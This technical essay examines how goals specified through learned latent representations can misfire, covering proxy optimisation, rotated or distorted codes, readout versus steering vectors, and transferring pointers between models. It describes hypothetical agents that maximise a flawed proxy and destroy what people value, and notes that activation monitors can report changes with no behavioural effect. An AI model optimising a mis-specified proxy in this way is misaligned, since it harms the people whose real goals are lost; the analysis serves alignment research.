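A slightly wrong readout usually gives slightly wrong reports, but an agent that maximises it can do much worse. The agent searches for worlds with high readings, and the easiest way to raise the reading may involve no diamond.

Two choices, a purchase and a gamble, distinguish the possible errors. In the purchase, the agent has a budget of 100 and can buy diamond at 10 per unit or graphite at 1 per unit. In the gamble, it can take 50 units of diamond for certain or an even chance of 120 units or none, with the same amount of graphite either way. Let z₁ and z₂ be the amounts of diamond and graphite that the agent adds to the world, each measured in standard deviations.

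| What the agent maximises | What it buys | What it does with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond: z₁ | 10 units of diamond | Takes it (average 60) |
| Wrong coordinate: z₂ | 100 units of graphite | Doesn't care |
| Flipped sign: −z₁ | No diamond | Prefers the sure 50, as the smaller average |
| Mixture: 0.866z₁ + 0.5z₂ | 100 units of graphite | Takes it |
| Distorted scale: √z₁ | 10 units of diamond | Prefers the sure 50 |

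The mixture fails the purchase and passes the gamble, while the distorted scale does the opposite.

### Wrong coordinates and flipped signs

An agent that maximises graphite is indifferent to diamond, but it may still reduce the amount of diamond if the two compete for resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world with L attributes, each with a lowest possible value. A physical constraint limits the attributes jointly, so lowering one frees resources for the others. The agent maximises a proxy that rises with some attributes and ignores the rest.

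They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest value. If some diamond were left, an agent maximising graphite could give up a little of it, use the freed resources to make a little more graphite, and raise its score, so the state would not be final. This trade is physically possible because diamond turns into graphite when heated strongly enough without air.

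Their main theorem assumes that a person values all L attributes and that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for that person. Optimising any fixed proxy that ignores an attribute then eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided that the ignored attribute can fall far enough. The amount of diamond can't fall below zero, so the graphite maximiser can destroy only the diamond that exists, whereas a variable such as a country's net wealth has no such lower limit.

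A flipped sign is worse in principle. When outcomes are certain, the agent ranks every pair backwards, and it would destroy diamond even if it gained nothing else. But this error is the easiest to find, because comparing one world that has more diamond with one that has less reveals it.

### A mixture that buys no diamond

The weights 0.866 and 0.5 are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, so if training happened to rotate a LeJEPA code by 30 degrees, one of its coordinates would be exactly this mixture. For independent latents with unit variance, the mixture has a correlation of 0.87 with diamond, and many researchers would accept it as a decent measure of diamond.

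In the purchase, however, each unit of money raises the pointer's reading by 0.0866 if the agent spends it on diamond and by 0.5 if it spends it on graphite. The agent therefore spends all its money on graphite, and the reading rises to 50, compared with 8.66 for ten units of diamond. An agent that already owned 20 units of diamond and could sell them at the same price would sell them all to buy graphite. Losing the diamond would lower the reading by 17.3, but the 200 extra units of graphite would raise it by 100.

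With weights w₁ and w₂ and prices c₁ and c₂, the agent buys diamond only if

w₁/w₂ > c₁/c₂.

At a price ratio of 10, this requires a correlation above 0.995. An agent following a pointer that explained 99 per cent of the variance in diamond would still buy only graphite, and for any correlation below 1 there is some price ratio at which the same happens.

With thousands of latents, the distribution of the error also matters. Suppose a pointer has a correlation of 0.99 with diamond and spreads the rest of its weight evenly over 4,095 other latents. Each of them has a weight of about 0.0022, so the agent abandons diamond only if it can increase one of them about 450 times as much with the same effort. If a single latent has all the remaining weight, a factor of about seven is enough. Spreading the error out therefore helps, although an agent with 4,095 alternatives may well find one that is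 easy enough to increase.

A different kind of budget makes the same pointer nearly harmless. Suppose the agent can reach any state that satisfies

z₁² + z₂² ≤ 100.

The agent could get at most 10 units of diamond. Optimising the mixture takes the agent to the point (8.66, 5), so it loses only 13 per cent of the diamond. Under a limit on total length, the share of the possible diamond that the agent obtains equals the pointer's correlation with diamond.

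The two budgets differ in how much of the budget each additional unit uses. Under fixed prices, the hundredth unit of graphite uses as much as the first, so graphite is always the better choice. Under the length budget, each additional unit uses more than the last, and the agent switches to diamond once the next unit of graphite would use too much. Other constraints give results in between. Under 10z₁² + z₂² ≤ 100, for example, the agent gets 1.52 units of diamond out of a possible 3.16, a loss of 52 per cent.

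So we can't predict how much diamond an agent will produce from a correlation alone. We also need to know how hard it is to change each latent, which a linear probe's accuracy doesn't measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a quantity that captures this dependence. The sensitivity of an attribute is the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the cost of that increase:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ).

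They use this ratio for the person's true utility U, but we can also calculate it for the agent's pointer. With fixed prices, each attribute's ratio is constant, so all the money goes to the attribute with the highest ratio. With the length budget, an attribute's ratio falls as the attribute grows, which leads to a compromise between attributes.

The paper's example is a recommender system that affects four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If the system maximises only revenue plus engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, those two end at about 7.07 each and the others at zero. Utility is then about 14.1, while setting all four to 5 would give 20. In the paper's simulation, which started with high diversity and well-being, utility rose at first, then levelled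 off and fell below its starting value.

Their theorems are about attributes that the proxy leaves out, so they don't cover a mixture that includes every latent. But including diamond doesn't guarantee that the agent will buy any. In the purchase, the agent buys none even though the pointer gives diamond its largest weight.

The remedies they propose work differently for mixtures. One is to stop the agent from changing anything the proxy ignores, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. The equivalent for a mixture would be to hold graphite fixed, because only diamond could then raise the reading. But someone would have to tell the agent which changes leave graphite unchanged, and no single coordinate in a linearly mixed code identifies them.

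The other remedy, which suits mixtures rather well, is to let a person replace the proxy at regular intervals. After the agent has added 100 units of graphite, a labeller can report that the new world contains no added diamond. The corrected readout must then satisfy 0w₁ + 100w₂ = 0, so the weight on graphite has to be zero. By seeking high readings, the agent has reached the state where a label is most informative. With 4,096 latents, however, it may then exploit the next latent with a wrong weight, and thousands of corrections may be needed. The labeller must also be able to judge these increasingly strange worlds before the agent does anything irreversible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee of steady improvement assumes that the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

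### A distorted scale and the value of a gamble

On a square-root scale, a sure 50 units scores √50 ≈ 7.07, while an even chance of 120 units or nothing scores ½√120 ≈ 5.48 on average. The agent therefore takes the sure 50, even though the gamble gives 60 units on average. To this agent, the gamble is worth the same as a certain 30 units, half its true average.

Cubing the amount, by contrast, makes the agent too willing to gamble. Two laboratories could therefore have models that fit the data equally well and rank worlds in the same order by how much diamond they contain, yet one laboratory's agent would be timid and the other's reckless.

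A distorted scale can mislead an agent even when outcomes are certain. Suppose the goal is the total amount of diamond produced over two years, but the agent adds up one reading for each year, and each reading is the square root of that year's production. Producing 50 units in each year scores 14.1, while producing 120 units in one year and none in the other scores 11.0, so the agent chooses the plan that yields 100 units over the one that yields 120. Adding up readings in this way is common, since reinforcement learning usually trains agents to maximise a sum of rewards over time.

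The harm from the distortion depends on the size of the stakes. If the agent already has 40 units of diamond and the same pointer measures its total stock, it compares √90 with the average of √160 and √40, which are equal. With any larger stock, it takes the gamble, as it should. A smooth scale is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a wealthy agent that makes small bets behaves almost correctly.

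But the elementwise class includes much worse functions than the square root. With the scale z₁/(1 + z₁), no amount of diamond scores more than 1, and 10 units score 0.91. An agent that starts with nothing would choose a certain 10 units over a 90 per cent chance of a million.

An affine scale with a positive factor causes none of these problems, because it keeps averages in the same order. So once labels have picked out the right direction, a representation known up to an affine map supports a goal about expected amounts. A representation known only up to an arbitrary function of each component may isolate diamond perfectly and still fail that goal until someone calibrates the function for diamond.

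The two errors can also occur together. LeJEPA recovers straight scales only if the latents are Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues suggest, without a rigorous proof, that if all latents share some other distribution and change in the same way over time, the code will be a rotation of latents that have all passed through the same monotone curve. A coordinate might then be

0.866φ(z₁) + 0.5φ(z₂).

If φ were a square root, the agent in the purchase example would buy 2.3 units of diamond and 77 of graphite. This result is poor, but better than the one from the plain mixture, because the square root makes each extra unit of graphite count for less. This improvement isn't reliable, because a curve that bends the other way would make each extra unit count for more.

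### Why LeJEPA's planning theorem tolerates a rotation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the designer can name each attribute but has to leave some out. Later work on learned representations considers a designer who may be unable to name any attribute, because every coordinate is a mixture of attributes. Klindt and colleagues show that some goals can still be optimised correctly despite this mixing.

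Their theorem is about a planner that chooses a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T. Each action moves the world from one latent state to the next, possibly with some randomness. The planner minimises the expected total cost

E[ℓ_T(z_T) + Σ ℓ(zₜ₋₁, aₜ)],

where ℓ is the cost of each step and ℓ_T is the cost of the final state. Suppose the code is ẑ = Qz for an orthogonal matrix Q, and rotating or reflecting the state never changes a cost:

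ℓ(Rz, a) = ℓ(z, a) and ℓ_T(Rz) = ℓ_T(z) for every orthogonal R.

A planner that sees only ẑ then finds the same best actions, at the same expected cost, as a planner that sees z.

If a plan passes through the true states z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, the learned states are Qz₀, Qz₁, Qz₂ and so on. Setting R = Q in the condition shows that each learned state has the same cost as the corresponding true state, so the cost of the whole plan is also the same in both spaces. This is true of every plan, so the lowest-cost plan is the same too.

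The planner also has to know how its actions change the learned state. Klindt and colleagues don't prove that it can learn this, but a rotation shouldn't make this harder to learn, because it keeps linear dynamics linear and Gaussian noise Gaussian.

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes the condition on the costs as strong. Such a cost must stay the same under every rotation, so it can depend only on the length of the latent vector. That would permit the goal of bringing every latent close to its average, but hardly any goal that people have.

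Goals given by an example get around this restriction. Suppose the designer shows the planner a photograph of the desired world, and the cost is the squared distance between the final state and the state in the photograph, ‖z − z*‖². This cost changes if we rotate z and leave z* where it is. But the photograph passes through the same encoder as everything else, so training has rotated z* as well, and

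‖Qz − Qz*‖² = ‖z − z*‖².

For instance, suppose the code is (0.6z₁ − 0.8z₂, 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂), the current world is (3, 4) and the world in the photograph is (5, 1). Their codes are (−1.4, 4.8) and (2.2, 4.6). The distance between them is √13 in both spaces, so it can be measured from the codes without knowing the rotation or which direction represents diamond.

The goal "maximise variable k" has no such protection, because the designer specifies the index k directly instead of passing it through the encoder, so it doesn't rotate with the code. The planner maximises ẑ_k, the k-th coordinate of Qz. After a rotation by 30 degrees, this coordinate could be 0.866z₁ + 0.5z₂, and with fixed prices the planner buys graphite.

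Klindt and colleagues list linear value functions wᵀz among the objectives that their theorem covers, provided that someone specifies w in the learned coordinates. This is correct in the limited sense that the planner finds the best plan for a linear goal in the true world, with weights Qᵀw. But if the designer chose w = (1, 0) to get diamond, the planner pursues the wrong goal.

The same caveat applies to their treatment of quadratic costs, zᵀWz, which are standard in control engineering. If W rotates along with the code, the controller takes exactly the right actions. But if an engineer tries to keep diamond at its average level by penalising the square of the first learned coordinate, the actual cost is (0.866z₁ + 0.5z₂)², which is zero at (z₁, z₂) = (5, −8.66), even though diamond is five standard deviations too high there.

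### Goals given by an example

Matching an example is less safe when the ambiguity is a general linear map, because such a map distorts distances. Let the code be (z₁ + z₂, z₁ + 2z₂), and let the example again be the world (5, 1), whose code is (6, 7). Suppose the planner can't reach this world and has to choose between two others.

| World | True distance from the example | Code | Distance between codes |
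|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 1 | (5, 6) | 1.41 |
| (3, 2) | 2.24 | (5, 7) | 1 |

The planner chooses (3, 2), which is actually further from the example and has less diamond. Among linear maps, only rotations and reflections preserve every distance.

If the planner can reach the example exactly, and only the final state matters, the distortion does no harm, because the distance is zero at the example and positive everywhere else under any invertible map, linear or not. The problem arises when the planner has to weigh one kind of miss against another, as it does whenever its actions have uncertain results.

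Whitening the code is a partial fix that needs no labels. If the latents are uncorrelated with unit variance, whitening leaves only a rotation undetermined, so the planner measures distances correctly. If the latents are correlated, the whitened distances differ from the true ones, but they are the same in every linearly equivalent model.

A more basic limitation is that an example specifies every latent. A photograph of a vault with plenty of diamond also shows the lighting, the colour of the floor and where the guard was standing. Suppose there are 4,096 latents and the planner can reach two worlds. In the first, everything matches the photograph except that diamond is three standard deviations too low. In the second, diamond is right but every other latent is off by a tenth of a standard deviation. Their squared distances from the photograph are 9 and about 41, so the planner chooses the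 first world, which has too little diamond.

Specifying the goal with an example also sets a fixed target amount. If the example is a vault with five units of diamond, the planner would count a sixth as an error and might act to remove it. Stopping at a set amount would suit many purposes, but it is a different goal from making as much diamond as possible.

Two examples can specify a goal better than one. If two photographs differ only in the amount of diamond, and the ambiguity is a rotation, the difference between their codes lies along the diamond axis. "Go as far as possible in this direction" is then a goal about diamond alone. It works in every rotated model because the direction is computed from the encoded photographs and so rotates with the code, unlike a fixed coordinate index. However, it is hard to find two worlds that differ only in the amount of diamond.

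### The planning experiments

Klindt and colleagues tested planning on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm whose latents are the shoulder and wrist angles. They trained encoders on 100,000 pairs of small images in each of two conditions. In the Gaussian condition, they drew the angles from the idealised world their theorem assumes. In the trajectory condition, they took the angles from 10,000 episodes in which a trained agent moved the arm towards targets.

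In the Gaussian condition, the best linear readout explained 67 per cent of the variance in the angles when the persistence ρ was 0.3, and 95 per cent when it was 0.9 or more. The trajectories gave worse and less even results. The readout explained 80 per cent of the variance for the shoulder and 78 per cent for the wrist when the images were eight frames apart, but 71 per cent for the shoulder and about zero for the wrist when the frames were consecutive.

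For the planning test, they picked 30 pairs of start and goal images. They encoded both images in each pair, drew a straight line between the codes and marked 16 evenly spaced points on it, including both ends. To turn each point back into an arm position, they looked up the image with the nearest code in a library of 10,000 held-out frames. They then divided the length of the resulting path of joint angles by the straight-line distance between start and goal. A direct path scores 1, and longer paths score higher.

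The Gaussian encoder's paths were statistically indistinguishable from those of an oracle that used the true angles. The trajectory encoder's paths were longer. Across all the encoders, better linear recovery went with shorter paths.

This test supports a weaker claim than the theorem makes. Klindt and colleagues call the path length a control cost, but no controller moved the arm. Affine maps keep straight lines straight, so an encoder that badly distorted distances could also get a perfect score, as long as the distortion was linear and the nearest-code lookup still worked. The test can therefore distinguish linear codes from curved ones but not rotations from other linear maps, which is the distinction that matters for goals given as examples. All its goals were images, so it provides no evidence about maximising a single angle.

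The trajectory result is also worrying because the agent that produced those episodes was pursuing goals, which made its data unsuitable for LeJEPA. The wrist spent most of its time near two preferred positions, so its distribution was far from Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data by something close to a random walk. A diamond maximiser that kept retraining its encoder on its own experience would instead collect data while pursuing its goal. As it got better at making diamond, its data would move further from the conditions the theorem requires, and a pointer that was accurate at the start might become inaccurate.

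Zheng and colleagues tested controllers that do depend on individual coordinates. They randomly rotated the true latents, then used a few examples of how actions change the state to fit a planner that could use only a few of the resulting coordinates. This was one of six tests, which also covered image editing, short-term prediction and detecting surprising events. Undoing the rotation with DSReg improved the results on all six tests, and in nearly every run. All the environments were simulated, and they have yet to try the method on a physical robot.

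## Does being able to read a concept mean it can be changed on its own?

In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, controllers could act through only a few coordinates at a time. A planner that can use the whole code doesn't have this limit, and with enough labels it can read the amount of diamond from any linear mixture. But to represent a world with more diamond and the same graphite, it also needs the direction in which to move the code, and the readout doesn't determine that direction.

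### Reading and moving need different vectors

Suppose the code is ẑ = Az with

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]],

so ẑ₁ = z₁ + z₂ and ẑ₂ = z₂, where z₁ is diamond and z₂ is graphite. To read the latents we invert A, so the weights that read z_k are row k of A⁻¹. For diamond they are (1, −1), because ẑ₁ − ẑ₂ = z₁. To raise z_k by one unit and leave the other latents alone, we add column k of A to the code. For diamond this is (1, 0).

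Adding the readout weights to the code has a different effect. The world (3, 4) has the code (7, 4). Adding (1, −1) gives (8, 3), which is the code of the world (5, 3), so diamond rises by 2 and graphite falls by 1.

This mistake is easy to miss because pushing a code along the readout weights w for diamond raises the diamond reading by w·w, which is always positive. A researcher who checks only whether that reading went up will conclude that the push worked.

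Many pushes add exactly one unit of diamond.

| Push on ẑ | Change in diamond | Change in graphite |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | +1 | −1 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | +1 | −0.5 |
| (2, 1) | +1 | +1 |

The choice between them depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold graphite fixed, the clean push is (1, 0). If we hold total carbon fixed, it is (0, −1), which turns one unit of graphite into diamond. The readout of diamond is (1, −1) in both cases.

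Finding the readout and finding the push also require different evidence. With 4,096 latents and a linear ambiguity, 4,096 labels for diamond are enough to find its readout. Finding its push from readouts would take the readouts of all 4,096 latents, a matrix with about 16.8 million entries. Two photographs that differ only in diamond give the direction of the push under any linear ambiguity, as they did under a rotation, but they don't determine the readout.

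Under a rotation, the readout and push for each latent are the same vector, because the inverse of a rotation matrix is its transpose, so row k of A⁻¹ equals column k of A. Under permutation and scaling, the two vectors lie on the same axis. For example, for the code (2z₂, −5z₁), the readout of diamond is (0, −0.2) and the push is (0, −5). The readout and push point in the same direction for every latent exactly when the columns of A are perpendicular.

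Whitening makes the columns perpendicular if the latents are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, moving a whitened code along the readout of diamond changes every other latent in proportion to its covariance with diamond. With unit variances and a correlation of 0.6 between diamond and graphite, each added unit of diamond also adds 0.6 units of graphite.

### Angles between concepts depend on the code

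Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, proved that the only rule that turns readout weights into pushes consistently across all linearly equivalent codes is the one that always returns zero. For example, in a second code, (z₂, z₂ − z₁), the readout of diamond is again (1, −1), but the push that changes only diamond is (0, −1) instead of (1, 0). A rule that uses only the weights must return the same push for both codes, so it must be wrong for at least one.

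An inner product, which defines lengths and angles, would let us convert between readouts and pushes, but a linear ambiguity leaves the inner product undetermined too. In the true latents, diamond and graphite are perpendicular. In the code (z₁ + z₂, z₂), their pushes are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. Their readouts are (1, −1) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of −0.71. In the code (z₁ + z₂, z₁ + 2z₂), the cosine between the pushes is 0.95. Depending on A, this cosine can take any value strictly between −1 and 1.

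Researchers often overlook the difference because software stores both kinds of vector as a list of d numbers. Yao and colleagues give the example of a study by Bhalla and colleagues that used both probe weights and steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. The study added both to a model's activations and compared them by cosine. The cosine comparison is meaningful if the chosen angles are, but adding the probe weights to the activations also requires a fixed scale.

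In some parts of a language model, the angles between vectors are arbitrary even for a single trained network. An attention head compares a query vector with key vectors using inner products. In the ordinary form of attention, we can multiply all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose without changing any output, but this can change the cosines between keys. KeyDiff, a method that uses these cosines to decide which tokens to drop from memory, could drop different tokens in two copies of a model that compute the same function.

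Yao and colleagues accept that training produces a particular set of weights, and that the angles in those weights are facts about the model people use. But they argue that a researcher must show that the angles are stable across training runs before attributing them to anything more general than one run.

### The causal inner product

Embeddings that differ by a linear transformation can give a language model the same predictions, so the predictions don't determine which inner product to use. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed using the meanings of concepts to choose one. Their causal inner product makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays the same. For example, a word's language and the sex of the person it refers to are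 separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

Their concepts are binary, and each has two vectors, a readout direction u and a push v on the embedding. For example, u can be the unembedding of "queen" minus that of "king", which measures how strongly a context favours the female word. The push v is clean if its dot product with u is positive and its dot product with the readout direction of every separable concept is zero. These are again the row and column conditions, applied to the layer just before the softmax.

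If a causal inner product exists and there are enough separable concepts to span the space, it converts every readout into the matching push. To estimate it, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

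v = Cov(g)⁻¹u,

where Cov(g) is the covariance of the unembeddings over the whole vocabulary. The assumptions still leave one free number per dimension, which Park and colleagues set to 1 without a principled reason. For the concepts that form the basis, this choice affects the length of the push but not its direction.

This formula is consistent across linearly equivalent models because the covariance is computed from each model's own vectors and changes with them. Its weak point is the assumption that the concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If two concepts with equal variance had a correlation of 0.5 across words, and everything else were uncorrelated, a push that raised the log-odds of one by 1 would lower those of the other by 0.5.

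Park and colleagues tested the method on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For every concept except the one relating a thing to its parts, the differences between paired words pointed in clearly similar directions. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, though related ones such as the verb forms were not. After the words "Long live the", pushing the model towards female made "queen" the most likely next word, and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five. The same push raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but left the odds of "King" over "king" about the same.

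In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha and colleagues object that the perpendicular pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. According to Yao and colleagues, Golechha's group explains this by noting that directions in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, and that whitening can produce the pattern by itself. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of this LLaMA-2 model, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016.

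The criticism undermines the claim that these angles reveal how the model organises concepts, but it casts less doubt on whether the pushes can change one concept on its own. A push for one concept changes the log-odds of another by their causal inner product, so a value near zero means a small side effect, whatever the reason for it. But the experiments cover only a few dozen concepts, while the theorem needs as many separable concepts as the embedding has dimensions. They also cover only the final layer, whereas people usually steer models at earlier ones.

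Later work still relies on this geometry. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a linear concept partly by the requirement that moving along its direction leaves the probabilities of other attributes unchanged. Experiments are still needed to show whether a given vector in a real model meets that definition.

### Steering vectors with the same effect

Researchers make many steering vectors by averaging the activations for two contrasting groups of prompts, such as polite and rude ones, and subtracting one average from the other. Under ẑ = Az, the result is A times the average difference between the groups' latents, so adding it to ẑ corresponds to shifting the latents by that difference. This changes only the intended concept if, and only if, the groups don't differ on average in anything else. If the photographs rich in diamond also contain more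 graphite on average, adding the vector increases both.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ask whether a model's behaviour is enough to identify a single steering vector. They call two vectors observationally equivalent if, for every prompt and strength, adding either one at a given layer gives the same output.

Their argument for many equivalent vectors uses a linear approximation. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activations, adding αv changes the scores by about αJv. Take any vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. Then

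J(v + v₀) = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. The set of all such v₀ is the null space of J, and if it contains anything besides zero, infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v. However, J changes from prompt to prompt, so a single v₀ has to be in the null space for all of them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath built steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness from 50 pairs of prompts each. They added each vector at a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with and without a random perpendicular vector, and used classifiers to score the outputs for the trait. With ten random vectors per trait, adding the random vector changed the scores by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They count differences below 0.2 as negligible. With 50 random vectors, the average for each combination of trait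 and model ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and it exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations.

They also compared each contrast vector with the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the two vectors' trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment, two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions gave similar scores. Very different vectors may have the same effect, or neither vector may have much effect on sentiment.

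Other results count against the idea that the added vectors lay in the null space, where they would have had almost no effect on the model's raw output scores. On Qwen, steering for truthfulness moved these scores by a distance of 113, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 118. Across the five traits, the perpendicular vector's effect on the scores was 85 to 105 per cent as large as steering's on Qwen, and 54 to 84 per cent as large on Llama.

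Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that this extra shift was smaller than the distance between the outputs for v and for a random vector of the same length, but geometry alone would produce that difference. If v⊥ is perpendicular to v and equally long, the distance from v to v + v⊥ is the length of v, while the distance from v to an unrelated vector of that length is about √2 times as much. A network that responded equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of about 0.71 between the extra shift and the distance for a random vector. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Only Llama's, between 0.47 and 0.68, suggest that the perpendicular vectors had less influence than expected from their length.

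Their estimate of the null space is also indirect. In Llama, the activations for 200 prompts varied substantially in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions. But with one activation per prompt, the variation can't span more than 199 directions in any model. Pushing activations along a direction in which they vary little may also still have a strong effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the low-variation directions form the null space of J.

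In another test, the difference for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations on prompts like those used to build the vectors. The paper attributes this to the higher variance of the classifiers for these traits. But this measure divides the difference by the standard deviation, so higher variance should make a given difference look smaller.

The experiments therefore show less than the title claims. A random perpendicular vector usually has little effect on one trait score, but it changes the output in other ways. For a goal, this is arguably more worrying than the title's claim, because in the diamond example, someone who scores only diamond can't distinguish the pushes (1, 0) and (0, −1), even though one of them destroys graphite.

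A difference that never affects any output is mostly harmless. If a goal is about what the model does, every equivalent vector serves it equally well, and it doesn't matter which is the "real" diamond direction. But a monitor that reads the same activations may give weight to the v₀ part and report a change that has no effect on behaviour. The v₀ part may also begin to affect outputs if developers later attach a planner to that layer, retrain the layers above it, or move the vector to a different model.

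Whether a model can be steered also depends on the layer at which one pushes. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, looked for the direction at each layer that best separated English from Chinese sentences. In Qwen 3.5-2B, pushing along it at layer 18 made 99.4 per cent of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for random pushes of equal length. The push from English to Chinese was much less effective in early layers and around layer 12, and at layer 24, the last one, the output often became repetitive. So a direction that separates two languages in the activations may not control which one the model writes.

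Srivastav says that successful steering preserves meaning, but the measurements cover only the language, repetition and variety of the output. In one example, the unsteered English reply discusses a professor named in the prompt, while the steered Spanish reply asks what the user's query is about. In another, a refusal in Spanish remains a refusal after steering towards English. A few examples aren't enough to show that steering changed only the language.

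### Editing and control after DSReg

Zheng and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. The robot can't do this by changing a coordinate that mixes the positions of the cup and the knife.

The tests on randomly rotated states used three environments: TwoRoom (moving between two rooms), PushT (pushing a block) and FetchSlide (sliding a puck with a robot arm).

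The editing test used a start image and a goal image that differed mainly in one factor. The planner picked the coordinate that differed most between the two images' codes, moved only that coordinate, and retrieved the nearest existing image at each step. An edit succeeded if the last image matched the goal and the other factors stayed close to their starting values. A harder version of the block task changed two factors and let the planner move two coordinates. DSReg improved editing in all three environments.

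For control, they fitted a linear model to 64 recorded transitions to predict how actions change the code. Each coordinate's next value could depend on at most two inputs. The planner used this model to rank recorded eight-step action sequences by how close they should bring the system to a goal. The simulator then ran the top-ranked sequence.

| Environment | Control error before DSReg | Control error after DSReg |
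|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| PushT | 1.45 | 1.10 |
| FetchSlide | 1.24 | 0.85 |

The loss for ordinary image retrieval using the whole code didn't change, as expected for a rotation. The gains were smaller when an encoder had to learn the code from pixels. In that case, control error fell from 0.63 to 0.52, and the share of variance explained by five-step predictions rose from 0.74 to 0.81.

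These tests show that aligned coordinates help a module that can use only a few of them, but clean edits may still be possible with a mixed code. In the editing test, the start and goal differed almost only in the target factor, so the difference between their codes was already close to the clean push. A planner allowed to move along that whole difference would not have needed DSReg, but it would have needed a suitable goal image, which someone who wants to move the cup to a new place may not have.

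Retrieval also makes the editing test easier to pass. The nearest existing image always shows a possible scene, even if the edited code corresponds to none. A planner that passed the edited code directly to its prediction model would not have this safeguard.

### Finding the axes from changes in behaviour

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) uses the effects of changing one latent to align a language model's code with its concepts. In the main example, the model predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for well-paid occupations and no for badly paid ones, and its answer depends on gender for occupations in between. This gives four classes of behaviour and two latents, occupation and gender.

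They assume that the log-odds of the classes are linear in the latents. As with other softmax models, this recovers the latents up to an affine map. They also assume sparsity, meaning that for every latent, some pair of classes exists where changing that latent, and only that latent, can move an example from one class to the other.

To see how this removes the mixing, take two examples that differ by δ in latent r and agree on every other latent. If ẑ = Az + b, then

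ẑ′ − ẑ = δ × (column r of A).

Training favors differences that are nonzero in only one coordinate. If this holds for every latent, each column of A has a single nonzero entry, and the only remaining ambiguities are permutation, scaling and a shift. The method works by finding the pushes, and once each push lies along its own axis, the readout lies along that axis too.

Nobody labels which pairs differ in a single latent, so the training objective samples examples from two classes and looks for the pair that best fits a one-coordinate change. With many examples, a code that mixes latents might also contain pairs that differ in just one of its coordinates, so it is hard to predict from the theorem alone how well the method will work in practice.

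Goyal and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, using the same matched-correlation score as the DSReg tests. With two latents and a linear mixing function, the method scored 0.99, compared with 0.76 for an autoencoder and 0.60 for an autoencoder that also predicted the class. With three latents and a nonlinear function that mixed all of them, the method scored 0.89, the plain autoencoder 0.78 and the class-predicting autoencoder 0.86, so the method's lead over the better baseline shrank from 0.23 to 0.03. In that case, the method still led by 0.89 to 0.54 on a separate measure of whether each coordinate captured only one latent.

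Another test uses real biographies and simulated answers, and a separate study examines why Llama-3.1-8B refuses some requests. The refusal study can't directly confirm that the learned axes are the right ones, because the true latent variables are unknown.

For a goal about diamond, the method needs behaviour that changes when only diamond changes. A model that values stones by the jewellers' heat-conduction test wouldn't show such behaviour, because moissanite also passes. The method would then find an axis that represents the test result.

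## Can a goal specified in one model be transferred to another?

A pointer is written for one representation. If developers retrain an agent's world model or replace it with a larger one, the weights that pick out diamond in the old representation will generally pick out something else in the new one. The old model and its pointer can label inputs for the new model, so the developers may not have to collect thousands of new labels.

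### Copying the pointer

Suppose we run both models on the same unlabelled photographs and store both codes for each one.

If the codes differ only by a permutation with scaling, we correlate the old diamond coordinate with every new coordinate and pick the one with the strongest correlation, positive or negative. The regression slope then gives the sign and scale. If the old and new coordinates are also related by an unknown monotone curve, we use rank correlation to find the coordinate and plot the old one against the new one to trace the curve. Calibrating that curve from human labels takes many labeled points, but here each photograph gives a point without a label.

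If the codes differ by a linear map, write ẑ for the old code and ẑ′ = Aẑ for the new one. Regressing ẑ′ on ẑ gives A, and since

wᵀẑ = wᵀA⁻¹ẑ′ = (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀẑ′,

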